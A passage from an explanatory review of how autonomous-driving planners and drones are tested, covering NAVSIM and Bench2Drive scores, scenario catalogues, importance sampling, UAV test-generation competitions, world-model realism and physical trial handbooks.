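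Papers usually report the average PDMS over all test frames, multiplied by 100. *S2Planner* (2026) warns against calculating this figure from the averages of the separate terms. For example, the end-to-end planner UniAD has published averages of 97.8 for NC, 91.9 for DAC, 92.9 for TTC and 78.8 for EP, with comfort close to 100. Putting these into the formula gives about 79, but UniAD's PDMS is 83.4. The formula gives too low a result because one bad plan often fails several terms at once, and multiplying the averages counts that failure more than once.

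The choice of scenes matters even more. On the unfiltered recordings, a rule that keeps the car's speed and heading constant scores 79, and the human drivers score 91. The benchmark excludes frames where this rule scored above 80, because they were too easy, and frames where the human scored below 80, because they often had labelling errors. On the remaining frames, the rule scores 22 and the humans score 95.

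A PDMS therefore describes performance on selected difficult moments and can't be used to estimate how often a planner would fail in ordinary traffic. The leading systems typically have an average NC of about 98.5. If all of a planner's collisions were with road users, that score would mean it crashed in 1.5% of the 4-second tests, or about once every four and a half minutes of simulated driving. The planner would probably do much better in ordinary traffic, where most moments are easier, it can revise its plan continually, and other drivers can brake.

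When a simulation replays recorded traffic, the other drivers don't react to the planned path. A reasonable merge can end in a collision because the driver behind never makes room. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* adds that a dangerous cut-in can look safe because the driver behind never brakes suddenly or swerves.

### The extended score and a second look

NAVSIM's second version uses an extended score, EPDMS. *SparseDriveV2* (2026), which presents one of the leading planners, gives it as:

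EPDMS = NC × DAC × DDC × TL × (5 EP + 5 TTC + 2 LK + 2 C + 2 EC) ÷ 16

The new terms cover driving in the correct direction (DDC), obeying traffic lights (TL), keeping to the lane (LK) and an additional comfort check (EC). According to *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026), the scorer sets a term to 1 if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. This avoids penalizing a planner for, say, crossing a line to get past a parked lorry. However, a planner that crosses the line far more recklessly than the human did also scores 1 on that term.

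A harder set of scenes, navhard, gives the planner a second turn. The benchmark's developers rendered images in advance from positions the car might have reached after the first 4 seconds. The planner makes a new 4-second plan from each of these positions, and the positions closest to where its first plan ended count most. *CodeWAM* (2026) gives the weights, which are proportional to:

exp(−distance² ÷ 0.2), with the distance in metres

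Suppose the first plan scores 0.9 and ends 0.3 m from one prepared position and 0.6 m from another. The two positions then have weights of about 0.79 and 0.21. If the planner scores 0.8 from the nearer position and 0.2 from the farther one, its second-stage score is about 0.68, and its score for the scene is 0.9 × 0.68 ≈ 0.61. A planner that starts well but cannot recover from its own small errors now loses points, although the scoring covers only 8 seconds.

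Both versions have some support from closed-loop tests. *NAVSIM* found that PDMS agreed better than displacement-based scores with closed-loop results in nuPlan, a simulator built on recorded traffic. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the two-stage score and 8-second closed-loop scores in nuPlan, particularly for learned planners. Some of this agreement is expected because PDMS reimplements nuPlan's own closed-loop score. The *NAVSIM* comparison also used planners that received the true positions of all objects, so it could not show how well the scores agree when planners work from images.

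### Driving whole routes

The CARLA simulator can test planners that work from images, although the images are computer graphics. Its Driving Score is calculated for each route and then averaged:

Driving Score = percentage of the route completed × the penalty factor for each infraction

The score is multiplied by 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle and 0.70 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route after one vehicle collision and one red light scores 100 × 0.60 × 0.70 = 42.

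These factors penalise crashes lightly. A car that hits a pedestrian and then finishes the route scores 50, the same as a car that gets stuck halfway without breaking any rule. The score also falls as the route gets longer, even if the car breaks rules at the same rate. A car that runs one red light per kilometre scores 70 on a 1 km route but 17 on a 5 km route.

Bench2Drive, now a common closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end planners, uses 220 short CARLA routes covering 44 kinds of interactive scenario. It reports a Driving Score and a success rate, which is the share of routes the car completes without any infraction. Researchers calculate the Driving Score in two ways. The older CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.70 each time the car drives too slowly, while Bench2Drive's own protocol reports speed separately and allows more time. The planner Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the CARLA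 protocol and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's, so a Driving Score is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies the protocol.

### Do the open-loop scores predict the Driving Score?

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, a May 2026 paper by researchers at Bosch, compares published results from NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. Of the 15 planners it covers, eight had complete results on both benchmarks.

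| Planner | PDMS | Collision term (NC) | Progress term (EP) | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

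The study uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the planners in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation with Driving Score was 0.90 for PDMS, 0.83 for progress alone and 0.45 for the collision term alone. All eight planners had collision terms between 97.8 and 99.5, which leaves very little difference to rank them by, so the low correlation does not mean that avoiding collisions matters little.

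For displacement error, the researchers used a different set of seven planners and found no significant correlation. They report a value of −0.36, but this does not follow from their own table. The squared differences between the planners' ranks add up to 64, which gives:

1 − (6 × 64) ÷ (7 × 48) ≈ −0.14

If planners with smaller errors drove better, the correlation would be negative, but −0.14 is very weak. The correction doesn't change the study's conclusion, since neither value is close to significant. With only seven planners, though, a correlation would have to be stronger than about 0.79 in either direction to be significant, so the data cannot rule out a moderate relationship.

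PDMS and the Driving Score disagree most clearly on SafeDrive. It has the best collision, drivable-area and time-to-collision terms of all eight and ranks third on PDMS, but only fifth on the Driving Score. The researchers attribute this to excessive caution. A car that is slightly slow loses a couple of points in a 4-second test. On a whole route, it may miss a green light, wait through the red phase, collect penalties for slow driving and run out of time.

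This could happen, but the study's data don't support it well. SafeDrive has the third-highest progress term, above Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, yet both beat it on Driving Score. According to the study, the scores in this comparison also follow Bench2Drive's protocol, which leaves slow driving out of the Driving Score. SafeDrive may still have lost points by getting stuck or running out of time. A count of its infractions would settle the question, but the study does not include one.

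The 0.90 is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.98, because it is based on only eight planners. The results come from published tables, mostly from single runs, and the researchers estimate that a planner's Driving Score can vary by about 5 points between runs. The planners also differ in their cameras, networks and training data.

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), lists both scores for three more planners, which allows a rough check. AutoVLA has a PDMS of 89.1 and a Driving Score of 78.8, DriveDPO has 90.0 and 62.0, and EvaDrive has 94.9 and 65.0. Adding them to the original eight lowers the correlation from 0.90 to 0.63, which shows how much the result depends on which planners are in the sample. However, 0.63 is not a better estimate, because the Bosch researchers tried to include only planners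 with the same configuration on both benchmarks, and the survey's table doesn't show whether these three would qualify.

PDMS therefore looks like a better guide to closed-loop driving than displacement error, though probably not as good as a correlation of 0.90 would imply. Even a perfect correlation would only show that a test on recordings agrees with a simulator, which would still have to be checked against real vehicles.

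### Larger versions of the same model

Open-loop results are more useful for comparing versions of one design. At Waymo, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, trained models of different sizes on up to 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Their open-loop measure was the training loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to what road users actually did. As they spent more computing power on training, the loss fell along a predictable curve, and results in closed-loop simulation improved along with it. The Bosch study gives the curve for closed-loop failures as:

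Failure rate = a × Cᵇ + K

C is the computing power used for training, b is negative, and K is the failure rate that would remain no matter how much computing power the developers added.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a smaller experiment with another simulator. Models collided and left the road less often as the researchers added training data, but for models that imitate human drivers, the improvement levelled off after about 20,000 scenes.

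*Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined various motion prediction models with planners and found that more accurate predictions did not always lead to better driving. Some smaller versions of the models, with up to 86% fewer parameters, produced driving as good as or better than the full-sized versions did. Driving quality also depended on whether a model's predictions stayed consistent from one moment to the next, which a score for single predictions does not measure.

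These findings are compatible. More data and computing power tend to improve everything about a model at once, so almost any sensible score will improve along with its driving. But two different designs can have the same loss and quite different weaknesses. A developer can reasonably use open-loop loss to decide whether to train a larger version of the same model, but it is weak evidence for choosing between two unrelated planners. Waymo's models received processed descriptions of the scene instead of camera images, so their results do not cover failures of perception.

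### Scores near the ceiling

The table shows the highest scores listed by Yang and colleagues or in the Bosch study, both from 2026.

| Test | Highest score | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| NAVSIM, first version (PDMS) | 94.9 | EvaDrive |
| NAVSIM, second version (EPDMS) | 90.1 | SparseDriveV2 |
| navhard (two-stage EPDMS) | 52.0 | EponaV2 |
| Bench2Drive (Driving Score) | 89.7 | TakeVLA |
| Bench2Drive (success rate) | 73.7% | TakeVLA |

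EvaDrive's score of 94.9 is practically the same as the human drivers' 95, and *Driving on Registers* (2026) also describes its planner as close to human level on NAVSIM. The scores include progress and comfort as well as safety, so a near-human score doesn't mean that a planner would crash as rarely as a human. On Bench2Drive, EvaDrive's success rate is 40%, so it failed to finish, or broke a rule, on three out of five short routes. Even TakeVLA, the best of the planners listed, failed on about 58 of the 220 routes.

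Scores this close together also make it hard to tell which planner is better. Of the 21 planners with a PDMS in the survey by Yang and colleagues, 18 score between 89 and 92. The test set has about 12,000 frames, but according to *SparseDriveV2* they come from only 136 scenes. A lead of half a point could therefore easily come from a handful of scenes.

Some developers now also use PDMS or EPDMS as the training reward. A rising score then shows that the training worked, but it is weaker evidence that the planner drives better, since the planner may have learned whatever earns points most easily. Yang and colleagues warn that one easy component can raise a combined score, and they recommend checking the components separately and testing on harder scenes.

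Scores on navhard still leave plenty of room for improvement. Results from NAVSIM's second version should be compared with some care, because its developers have corrected the benchmark and *Driving on Registers* reports results from before the fix separately. The paper also reports that the scenes used to tune its planner for this version overlap with the navhard test scenes, an overlap the benchmark's developers had approved. This can raise a planner's score without improving its performance on new scenes.

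A planner can also have a high average score even if it depends on familiar conditions. Guan and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs familiar scenes with altered versions, on which strong planners sometimes did much worse.

### Drones with different airframes

The same planning software may have to fly drones with very different power and agility. *FLYINGTRUST* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these differences matter by simulating 36 quadrotors (drones with four rotors) in seven kinds of scenario, including a forest, a maze, narrow gaps and a sudden drop. Half of the airframes had the measurements of existing drones. The other half were virtual designs, most of them much more agile. Their thrust averaged 3.5 times their weight, compared with 2.3 for the existing drones.

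Li and colleagues compared three conventional planners, which calculate a path by optimization, with NavRL, which learned to fly by trial and error in simulation. They also included a drone that flew straight ahead without avoiding anything. They ran ten flights with each planner for every combination of airframe and scenario. A flight succeeded if the drone reached its goal within 90 seconds without a collision and settled within 2 m of it.

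The ranking of the planners changed with the airframe. On the most agile virtual drones, the conventional EGO-Planner had the highest success rate. On the less capable virtual drones, all three conventional planners did little better than flying straight ahead. On the airframes modelled on existing drones, NavRL was the most successful, and its results hardly changed as the airframes became less capable. One likely reason is that NavRL never flew faster than about 1 m/s, although the limit was 4 m/s, so its flights rarely required much of the airframe. NavRL's developers may have tuned it for other conditions, and one learned planner cannot represent all learned planners.

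Success depended just as much on the scenario. Among tilted cylinders, NavRL succeeded in more than 75% of flights and EGO-Planner in around 35%. At the sudden drop, EGO-Planner succeeded in 55% and NavRL in fewer than 5%. NavRL only turned right to avoid obstacles and did not pitch as the drop required, which Li and colleagues attribute to gaps in its training data.

Li and colleagues also combine the results into one score, with extra weight for the existing airframes and the common scenarios. Before a penalty for uneven performance, NavRL leads the conventional Fast-Planner by 37.8 to 37.3. But NavRL's score leaves out the scenario with random irregular obstacles, which the researchers could not run in the simulator NavRL used. Fast-Planner succeeded in only 15% of flights in that scenario. Without it, Fast-Planner would score about 41 and lead NavRL even before the penalty. Li and colleagues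 advise against comparing NavRL's combined score directly with the others.

The results for similar airframes and obstacles are more useful to someone choosing a planner than this overall ranking, but they are much less precise. Eight successes in ten flights are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 44% to 97%, whereas an average over all 36 airframes in one scenario uses 360 flights. Even the existing drones flew only in simulation, with no moving obstacles and without the sensor noise, delays and worn parts that Li and colleagues want to add in later versions.

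## Searching for failures in simulation

The benchmarks above give every planner the same scenarios and average the scores. Engineers also use simulators to look for failures. They may check that the vehicle handles every scenario in a fixed catalogue, search for any situation in which it fails, or estimate how often it would fail in ordinary use.

All three kinds of test produce a count of failures out of total runs, so their results are easy to confuse. Suppose a developer reports 30 crashes in 100 simulated runs. If the runs came from a catalogue, the car cannot yet handle 30 of the required scenarios. If a search program chose them, it found 30 ways to make the car crash, some of which may be nearly identical. We can infer that the car crashes on about 30% of ordinary trips only if the runs were a random sample of those trips.

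### Scenario catalogues

In scenario-based assessment, engineers describe a traffic situation using a few adjustable quantities, then test selected values. For a car cutting in, these can be its distance from the test vehicle and the difference in their speeds. ISO 34502 is an international standard for this kind of assessment. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a framework for hazards that arise without any malfunction, which ISO 21448 also covers.

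A catalogue's pass rate is not a failure rate because every scenario counts equally, however often it occurs on the road. Suppose car A fails only one of 100 scenarios, but that one comes up every 1,000 miles. Car B fails ten, each of which comes up once in 10 million miles. A passes 99% of the catalogue and B passes 90%, yet A would fail about 1,000 times per million miles and B about once. To get a failure rate, engineers have to weight each scenario by how often it occurs:

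Failures per mile = the sum, over scenarios, of (occurrences per mile × probability of failing)

Even this total leaves out every situation that is missing from the catalogue.

According to a session report on the regulatory website GlobalAutoRegs, the co-chair of the group drafting the new United Nations rules for automated driving said in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough. A manufacturer can use scenario tests as part of that evidence, but has to explain why they are sufficient.

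The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules on 24 June 2026. Regulation No. 185, the version for countries that recognise each other's vehicle approvals, covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The United States, Canada and China voted for the same rules under a separate treaty without mutual recognition, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report. A UN official told AFP he expected the rules to take effect in January 2027, which fits the six-month objection period that began in July.

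China may put more weight on fixed scenarios. Its own mandatory standard, which was awaiting approval in June, added standardised test scenarios to the UN approach (王, 2026, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet*).

### Fourteen driving tasks

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source automated driving system, on 14 tasks. They ran it in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility. They gave it the true positions of all objects, so the results cover its decisions but not its perception.

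For the cut-in task, they took 11,701 examples from recorded traffic and sorted the possible cases by how hard the test car would have to brake. A high-risk case needed harder braking than 99% of human drivers had used. They left out trivial cases and unavoidable collisions, and tested the riskier cases more densely. They ran each case three times, and if the car collided in any run, it failed that case and the whole task.

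Autoware passed six of the 14 tasks. An earlier version of the study, Liu, Yan and colleagues' *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), also reports six passes in its results, but only four are for the same tasks. For six tasks, the table shows the share of tests that ended in a collision, with the number of cases in brackets. The 2025 figures count a case as failed if any of its runs failed, while the 2026 figures appear to count individual runs.

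| Task | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a car cutting in | 30% (46) | 0% (36) |
| Respond to a car drifting over from the next lane | 15% (46) | 0% (36) |
| Turn left across traffic | 0% (53) | 2.6% (91) |
| Merge into a roundabout | 0% (40) | 6.7% (40) |
| Respond to a car turning right | 54% (72) | 2.8% (72) |
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 79% (33) | 79% (33) |

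The researchers changed the number of cases for some tasks, so a different selection of cases may explain part of the difference. This explanation is less obvious for the roundabout and the right-turning car, where the number of cases stayed the same. A count of six passes is therefore a poor summary of how the system drives, and concluding from it that nothing changed between the two versions would be misleading.

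The pedestrian task is more informative because the failure rate was high both times. In one low-risk case from 2025, the pedestrian started 14.7 m away. Autoware braked late, never harder than 2.5 m/s², and hit the pedestrian. A developer can act on a result like that without knowing how often pedestrians cross there.

Defining a pass as avoiding every collision can also miss other unsafe behavior. In the 2026 tests, Autoware passed the cut-in task but overreacted in 81% of the tests, which would risk a rear-end collision on a real road.

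Liu and colleagues attach a confidence level to each passed task, with a target of 95% in these tests. They assume that a system that passes one case will also pass similar ones, and they treat a narrower range of cases as similar when the risk is higher. In their example, they set the chance of a hidden failure within that range to zero. This is a strong assumption for learned software, which can fail in small, isolated regions, and it can be wrong for other software too. In a separate test, Autoware got stuck at a roundabout only when it and another car were in a very specific relative position.

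### Finding ways to make a drone fail

Tests designed to find failures do not have to represent normal use. The UAV Testing Competition, which began in 2024, asks entrants to write programs that create difficult flights for PX4-Avoidance, the obstacle-avoidance module that Khatiri and colleagues used to test their monitor. Each program receives a planned route and places boxes along it. The boxes must not overlap or extend beyond a set area. A test is critical if the drone comes within 1.5 m of a box.

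Simulating one flight can take several minutes, so the organisers limit the number of simulations. In 2025 and 2026, each program could run 100 for each route and then submit up to 20 tests for scoring. The organisers simulate each submitted test three times. A flight earns 5 points if the drone comes closer than 0.25 m, 2 points between 0.25 and 1 m, and 1 point between 1 and 1.5 m. Shrinah, Bennett and Eder (2026), in *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs*, give the test score as:

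Test score = 10 × average points ÷ (number of boxes² × average flight time in minutes)

Suppose a test uses two boxes, the flights last four minutes, and the closest distances are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 m. The average is (5 + 2 + 1) ÷ 3 ≈ 2.67 points, so the score is 26.7 ÷ (4 × 4) ≈ 1.7. With a third box and the same flights, the score would be 0.74. Simpler tests score higher, and they also make it easier for a developer to see what went wrong.

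The organisers also reward diversity, because a program could otherwise submit the same failure 20 times. In 2025, failures counted for 75% of the ranking and diversity for 25%. In 2026, failures counted for 50%, and variety in the boxes and variety in the resulting flight paths counted for 25% each.

The overall winner in 2025 used knowledge of how the drone plans its path. Shrinah and Eder (2025), in *Pseudo-Random UAV Test Generation Using Low-Fidelity Path Simulator*, explain that two boxes are enough to force the drone into an S-shaped path. The first box blocks the route off-centre, so the drone goes around the side that keeps it closer to its goal. The second, at a right angle to the first, prevents the drone from moving away as it turns back. Their program places the boxes partly at random, predicts the flight with a simplified simulator about ten times faster than the full one, and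 runs only promising layouts in the full simulator.

The entrant with the most critical tests does not always earn the highest score. In a later rescoring by Shrinah and colleagues, 24 of the winner's 57 scored tests were critical, compared with 40 of 60 for another entrant, PALM. But PALM had a lower failure score on all three routes, because the formula also depends on the closest distance, the number of boxes and the flight time.

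The table shows the same researchers' results under the 2026 rules. They added their own new program to the published results, so these are not the official standings. Path variety measures how much each flight differs from the one most like it, and the range covers the three routes.

| Program | Critical tests | Path variety | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent-UAV-Gen | 43 of 56 | 3.1–4.1 | 1 |
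| Shrinah and colleagues' program | 58 of 60 | 1.4–2.7 | 2 |
| TLQD | 21 of 60 | 14.4–39.6 | 3 |
| Surrealist | 21 of 53 | 1.0–4.3 | 4 |

Almost all of the new program's tests were critical, but they produced fairly similar flights. Its boxes were the most varied on every route, so different obstacles did not necessarily make the drone behave differently. TLQD found fewer than half as many critical cases, but its flights varied far more. A developer looking for several separate weaknesses might learn more from TLQD, although different flight paths can still have the same cause.

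The new program uses a neural network to predict how close the drone will come to a box, and simulates only the most promising layouts. During the search, 42% of its simulations were critical, compared with about 10% for the random layouts used to train the network. But training took another 2,716 simulations. Including these, the program found 375 critical cases in 3,616 simulations, also about 10%, although the training runs contained another 265. The saving therefore depends on reusing the network on many routes. The network's predictions were less accurate on the competition routes, with a typical error of 0.7 to 1.5 m, compared with 0.5 m on layouts like those in its training data.

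The programs chose obstacles that would cause trouble, so neither 42% nor 10% estimates how often a PX4 drone comes too close to an obstacle in normal flight. The planner in PX4-Avoidance is a conventional algorithm, so the results also do not show how a learned one would perform.

### Weighting rare events

Engineers can create dangerous events on purpose and still estimate a failure rate if they know how much more often the simulator produces each event than it would occur naturally. The method is called importance sampling. The probability of a crash is:

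P(crash) = the sum, over situations, of p × c

Here p is the natural probability of a situation, and c is the probability that the vehicle crashes in it. If the simulator instead produces the situation with probability q, multiplying and dividing by q leaves the total unchanged:

P(crash) = the sum, over situations, of q × (p ÷ q) × c

So engineers can run the simulator with the altered probabilities, give each crash a weight of p ÷ q, add up the weights, and divide by the number of runs.

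Suppose another driver runs a red light directly in front of the vehicle in one of every million ordinary runs. The engineers make this happen once in every hundred runs. Each crash that follows has a weight of 0.000001 ÷ 0.01 = 0.0001. If they see ten crashes in 10,000 runs, the estimate is:

10 × 0.0001 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0000001, or 1 in 10 million

About 100 of the 10,000 runs contain the event, and ten of those end in a crash. Multiplying this 10% crash rate by the event's original probability of one in a million gives the same result. Without changing the probabilities, it would take about 100 million runs to see ten such crashes.

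Ten crashes still leave considerable uncertainty, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 1.8 in 10 million. A single run can also change the estimate greatly. If the vehicle crashes once more, this time in an ordinary run without the red-light event, that crash has a weight of about 1 and raises the estimate to about 1 in 10,000. The method is still correct on average over many repetitions, but because one crash can outweigh all the others, testers should report how the weights are distributed as well as the number of crashes.

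A more serious problem arises if the simulator never produces a dangerous situation that occurs on real roads. Weighting cannot correct for crashes that could not happen in the simulation, so the estimate will be too low.

### A crash rate for simulated city driving

On a whole drive, other road users make thousands of decisions, and the weight of a run is the product of p ÷ q for all of them. If the simulator changed every decision, the weights would vary enormously. Liu and colleagues therefore change the behaviour of only one vehicle at a time, and only when it could cause a crash. They choose that vehicle by multiplying the natural probability of each manoeuvre by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash. The estimate uses a model of a human driver in place of the system under test, so the simulator may rarely create situations that reveal any weaknesses the system does not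 share with human drivers.

In an influential earlier study, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained neural networks to choose the dangerous manoeuvres. Almost every moment of ordinary driving is uneventful, so a network that learns by trial and error gets very little useful information from it. The team therefore removed the uneventful moments from the training data and joined the critical ones together. They then tested a real car on highway and urban test tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic, and reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

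In the 2026 assessment, Autoware drove about 3,500 laps of the simulated Mcity, which has signalised junctions and roundabouts. Liu and colleagues estimated 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles. Their figure for human drivers is 3.00 per million miles. The 2025 version reports the same numbers.

The estimate does not mean that automated cars in general crash a thousand times as often as people. Autoware is research software, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not match commercial systems. The human crash rate also comes from real-world statistics, which usually omit unreported minor collisions, while the simulated severity scale includes impacts below 5 mph. But Autoware received perfect information about surrounding objects, so a vehicle that had to detect them itself could have done worse.

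Autoware is also an undemanding test of importance sampling because it crashes often, once every 332 miles. At that rate, about 33,000 miles of ordinary simulated driving would produce 100 crashes, enough to estimate the crash rate to within about 20%. A car as safe as the average human driver would need about 33 million miles for the same precision. Importance sampling is much more valuable for cars that safe, but it is also harder to check because ordinary simulation produces fewer crashes for comparison.

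The same laps also revealed specific faults. Besides getting stuck at the roundabout, which the developers fixed, Autoware stopped in the middle of a junction for a car facing a red light, because its prediction module ignored traffic lights and predicted that the car would keep going. Autoware also failed to slow down for drivers who were about to take its right of way. These findings would be useful even if the crash rate were very inaccurate.

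### Near misses between drones and other aircraft

Drone developers often estimate how much a detect-and-avoid system reduces the risk of a collision. The system has to notice another aircraft and move out of its way. The usual measure is the risk ratio:

Risk ratio = near misses with the system ÷ near misses without it, over the same encounters

A near miss here is usually a pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 encounters, drawn in proportion to how often they occur. Without the avoidance system, 200 end in a near miss. With it, 30 of those near misses still happen, and its manoeuvres cause ten new ones. The risk ratio is 40 ÷ 200 = 0.2. Counting only the 30 that remain would give 0.15 and leave out the ten the system caused.

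A risk ratio is not a failure rate. If the drone has one encounter every 1,000 flight hours, the rate of near misses is:

(1 ÷ 1,000) × 0.02 × 0.2 = 4 per million flight hours

The same system near a busy airfield, with one encounter every ten hours, would have 400 per million hours even with the same risk ratio.

The ratio also depends on which encounters the developer simulates. Suppose it is 0.1 for aircraft that broadcast their position and 0.6 for aircraft that the drone has to detect with its own sensors. If 80% of the near misses without the system involve broadcasting aircraft, the overall ratio is 0.2. If only half do, it rises to 0.35, even though the drone is the same. A simulation that gives the drone the exact position of every aircraft would make the ratio look even better.

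### How realistic the traffic is

An estimated failure rate can only be as accurate as the model's assumptions about how often events occur in the real world. If drivers run red lights three times as often as the model assumes, the estimated rate of those crashes will be a third of the true rate. More runs will narrow the confidence interval but won't correct this error.

In the Mcity simulation, drivers make mistakes because each has a small chance of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. Liu and colleagues adjusted the probabilities of different mistakes until the mix of crashes resembled real crash statistics. The simulated human drivers then crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in reality. Part of this agreement comes from tuning the model to crash data, though the researchers take it as confirmation that the simulation is realistic. Testing the simulation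 on a city whose data was not used in the tuning would provide stronger evidence.

A model can also match the total number of crashes between human drivers and still be wrong about how people react to an automated car. Few human drivers stop at a green light to let through a car facing a red one, so crash records contain little information about what the driver behind the stopped car would do. Liu and colleagues also had no real data to compare with the simulation's traffic density, speeds and waiting times.

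### How realistic the images are

Testing camera-based systems in simulation requires simulated images, which learned simulators, often called world models, can generate as video. In *WorldLens*, Liang, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested how well such videos work for driving. They took detectors and planners trained on real data and ran them in the generated scenes.

In the open-loop test, the average PDM Score ranged from 71% to 79% across five world models. When the planner controlled the car, it completed only 7% to 14% of its route, often failing because the car collided with something or left the road. Liang and colleagues conclude that the generated data cannot yet adequately replace real data in closed-loop driving.

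That conclusion is plausible, but the planners may also have caused some of the failures. UniAD, one of the planners used, also did poorly in CARLA. The researchers give no comparable closed-loop result with real or otherwise trusted images, so it is unclear how many failures the world model caused.

The perception results provide clearer evidence because they have a reference value. The same 3D detector had an NDS of 22% to 33% on videos from six world models, compared with a reference maximum of 44.7%. Tracking fell further, from 36.3% to between 6.9% and 15.3%. The detector performed worst on OpenDWM's videos, even though human reviewers rated them the most realistic, at only 2.76 out of 10.

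Poor simulated images cause different problems depending on the aim of the test. If an engineer is looking for failures, a crash caused by a flickering image wastes some time, but they can inspect the video and discard the case. If the aim is to estimate how often failures occur, the same crash raises the estimate. Images that leave out glare or dirt on the lens can hide real failures, which lowers it. These errors may not cancel out, and importance sampling cannot remove them because it corrects only for changes in how often events occur.

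The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The most direct check is to run the same test in the simulator and with a real vehicle, then compare the results.

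## Trials on test courses, in flight and at sea

Physical trials can expose a vehicle to physical effects, delays and sensor faults that nobody thought to program into the simulator. For example, in *OmniRisk* (2026), a paper about drones that dodge flying objects, researchers launched a tennis ball, a plush toy and a foam basketball at a drone trained in simulation. The basketball was the hardest to avoid because it reflected weakly, so the drone was slow to start tracking it and sometimes lost it. The drone avoided the basketball in 86% of 50 indoor trials and 82% of 50 outdoor trials.

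Physical trials include the effects of real air and ground and of the people operating the vehicle. But they take far longer than simulated trials, so their results often come from a few dozen runs or fewer.

### Flying through doorways

The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (Norton, Ahmadzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes tests for small drones in tunnels and buildings, where they have no GPS. A University of Massachusetts Lowell team developed the tests under a US Army contract and used them on eight drones, including models from Skydio and Parrot. Pilots command the drones, so the results also depend on the pilot, the radio link and the controls.

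For the doorway test, the tester uses a real door or builds an opening 91 to 183 cm wide and at least 2 m tall, with a free space at least 3 m square on each side. Other versions use windows as small as 30 cm square and manholes as narrow as 46 cm. The tester records the wall and floor materials and whether each side is lit (at least 100 lux) or dark (less than 1 lux), because many drones use cameras to estimate their own movement. The tester also notes any side wall within 20 cm of the opening, because it can disturb the airflow or stop a drone whose obstacle avoidance requires more clearance than the doorway allows.

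In each trial, the drone starts to one side of the opening, turns towards it, flies through and moves off to the side again. In the easier version, the operator can walk along and keep the drone in sight. In the harder one, the operator stays at the launch point and relies on the video link. The drone may touch the frame, but the trial fails if it crashes and needs a person's help to fly again.

The handbook ties the number of trials to a confidence level. If a drone completes all n trials, the confidence that its true success rate is at least p is:

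Confidence = 1 − pⁿ

Ten successes without a failure give 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80% confidence in a success rate of at least 85%. Five successes without a failure give at least 80% confidence in a success rate of at least 70%. The handbook also lists ten successes and one failure as giving 85% confidence in a success rate of at least 75%, but the same method gives about 80%.

Its example results for two drones in a doorway show how much depends on the definition of failure:

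| | Drone A | Drone B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials completed | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Trials completed without a collision | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Total collisions | 9 | 3 |

Drone A, which may have a sturdier frame, is better if the drone only has to get through the doorway, while Drone B is better if the doorway contains something fragile. The handbook gives the same outcomes for a tunnel, so these figures are illustrations of the scoring rather than measurements of two products.

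The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* (University of Massachusetts Lowell, 2022) covers more than 230 tests of eight drones using 20 methods. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel, 2025) reports more than 100 further tests of eight drones in dense urban settings, using nine methods. Both average about 1.4 tests per drone for each method, although one test can contain many trials. With so few tests, there is little room to repeat one with different lighting or surfaces.

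### Turning several tests into an autonomy score

The DECISIVE handbook also combines test results into a contextual autonomy score, meant to show how well a drone can carry out a particular mission. The score has three parts, each rated from 0 to 1: mission complexity (how demanding a task the drone can handle), environmental complexity (how difficult the surroundings can be) and human independence (how little the drone needs its operator).

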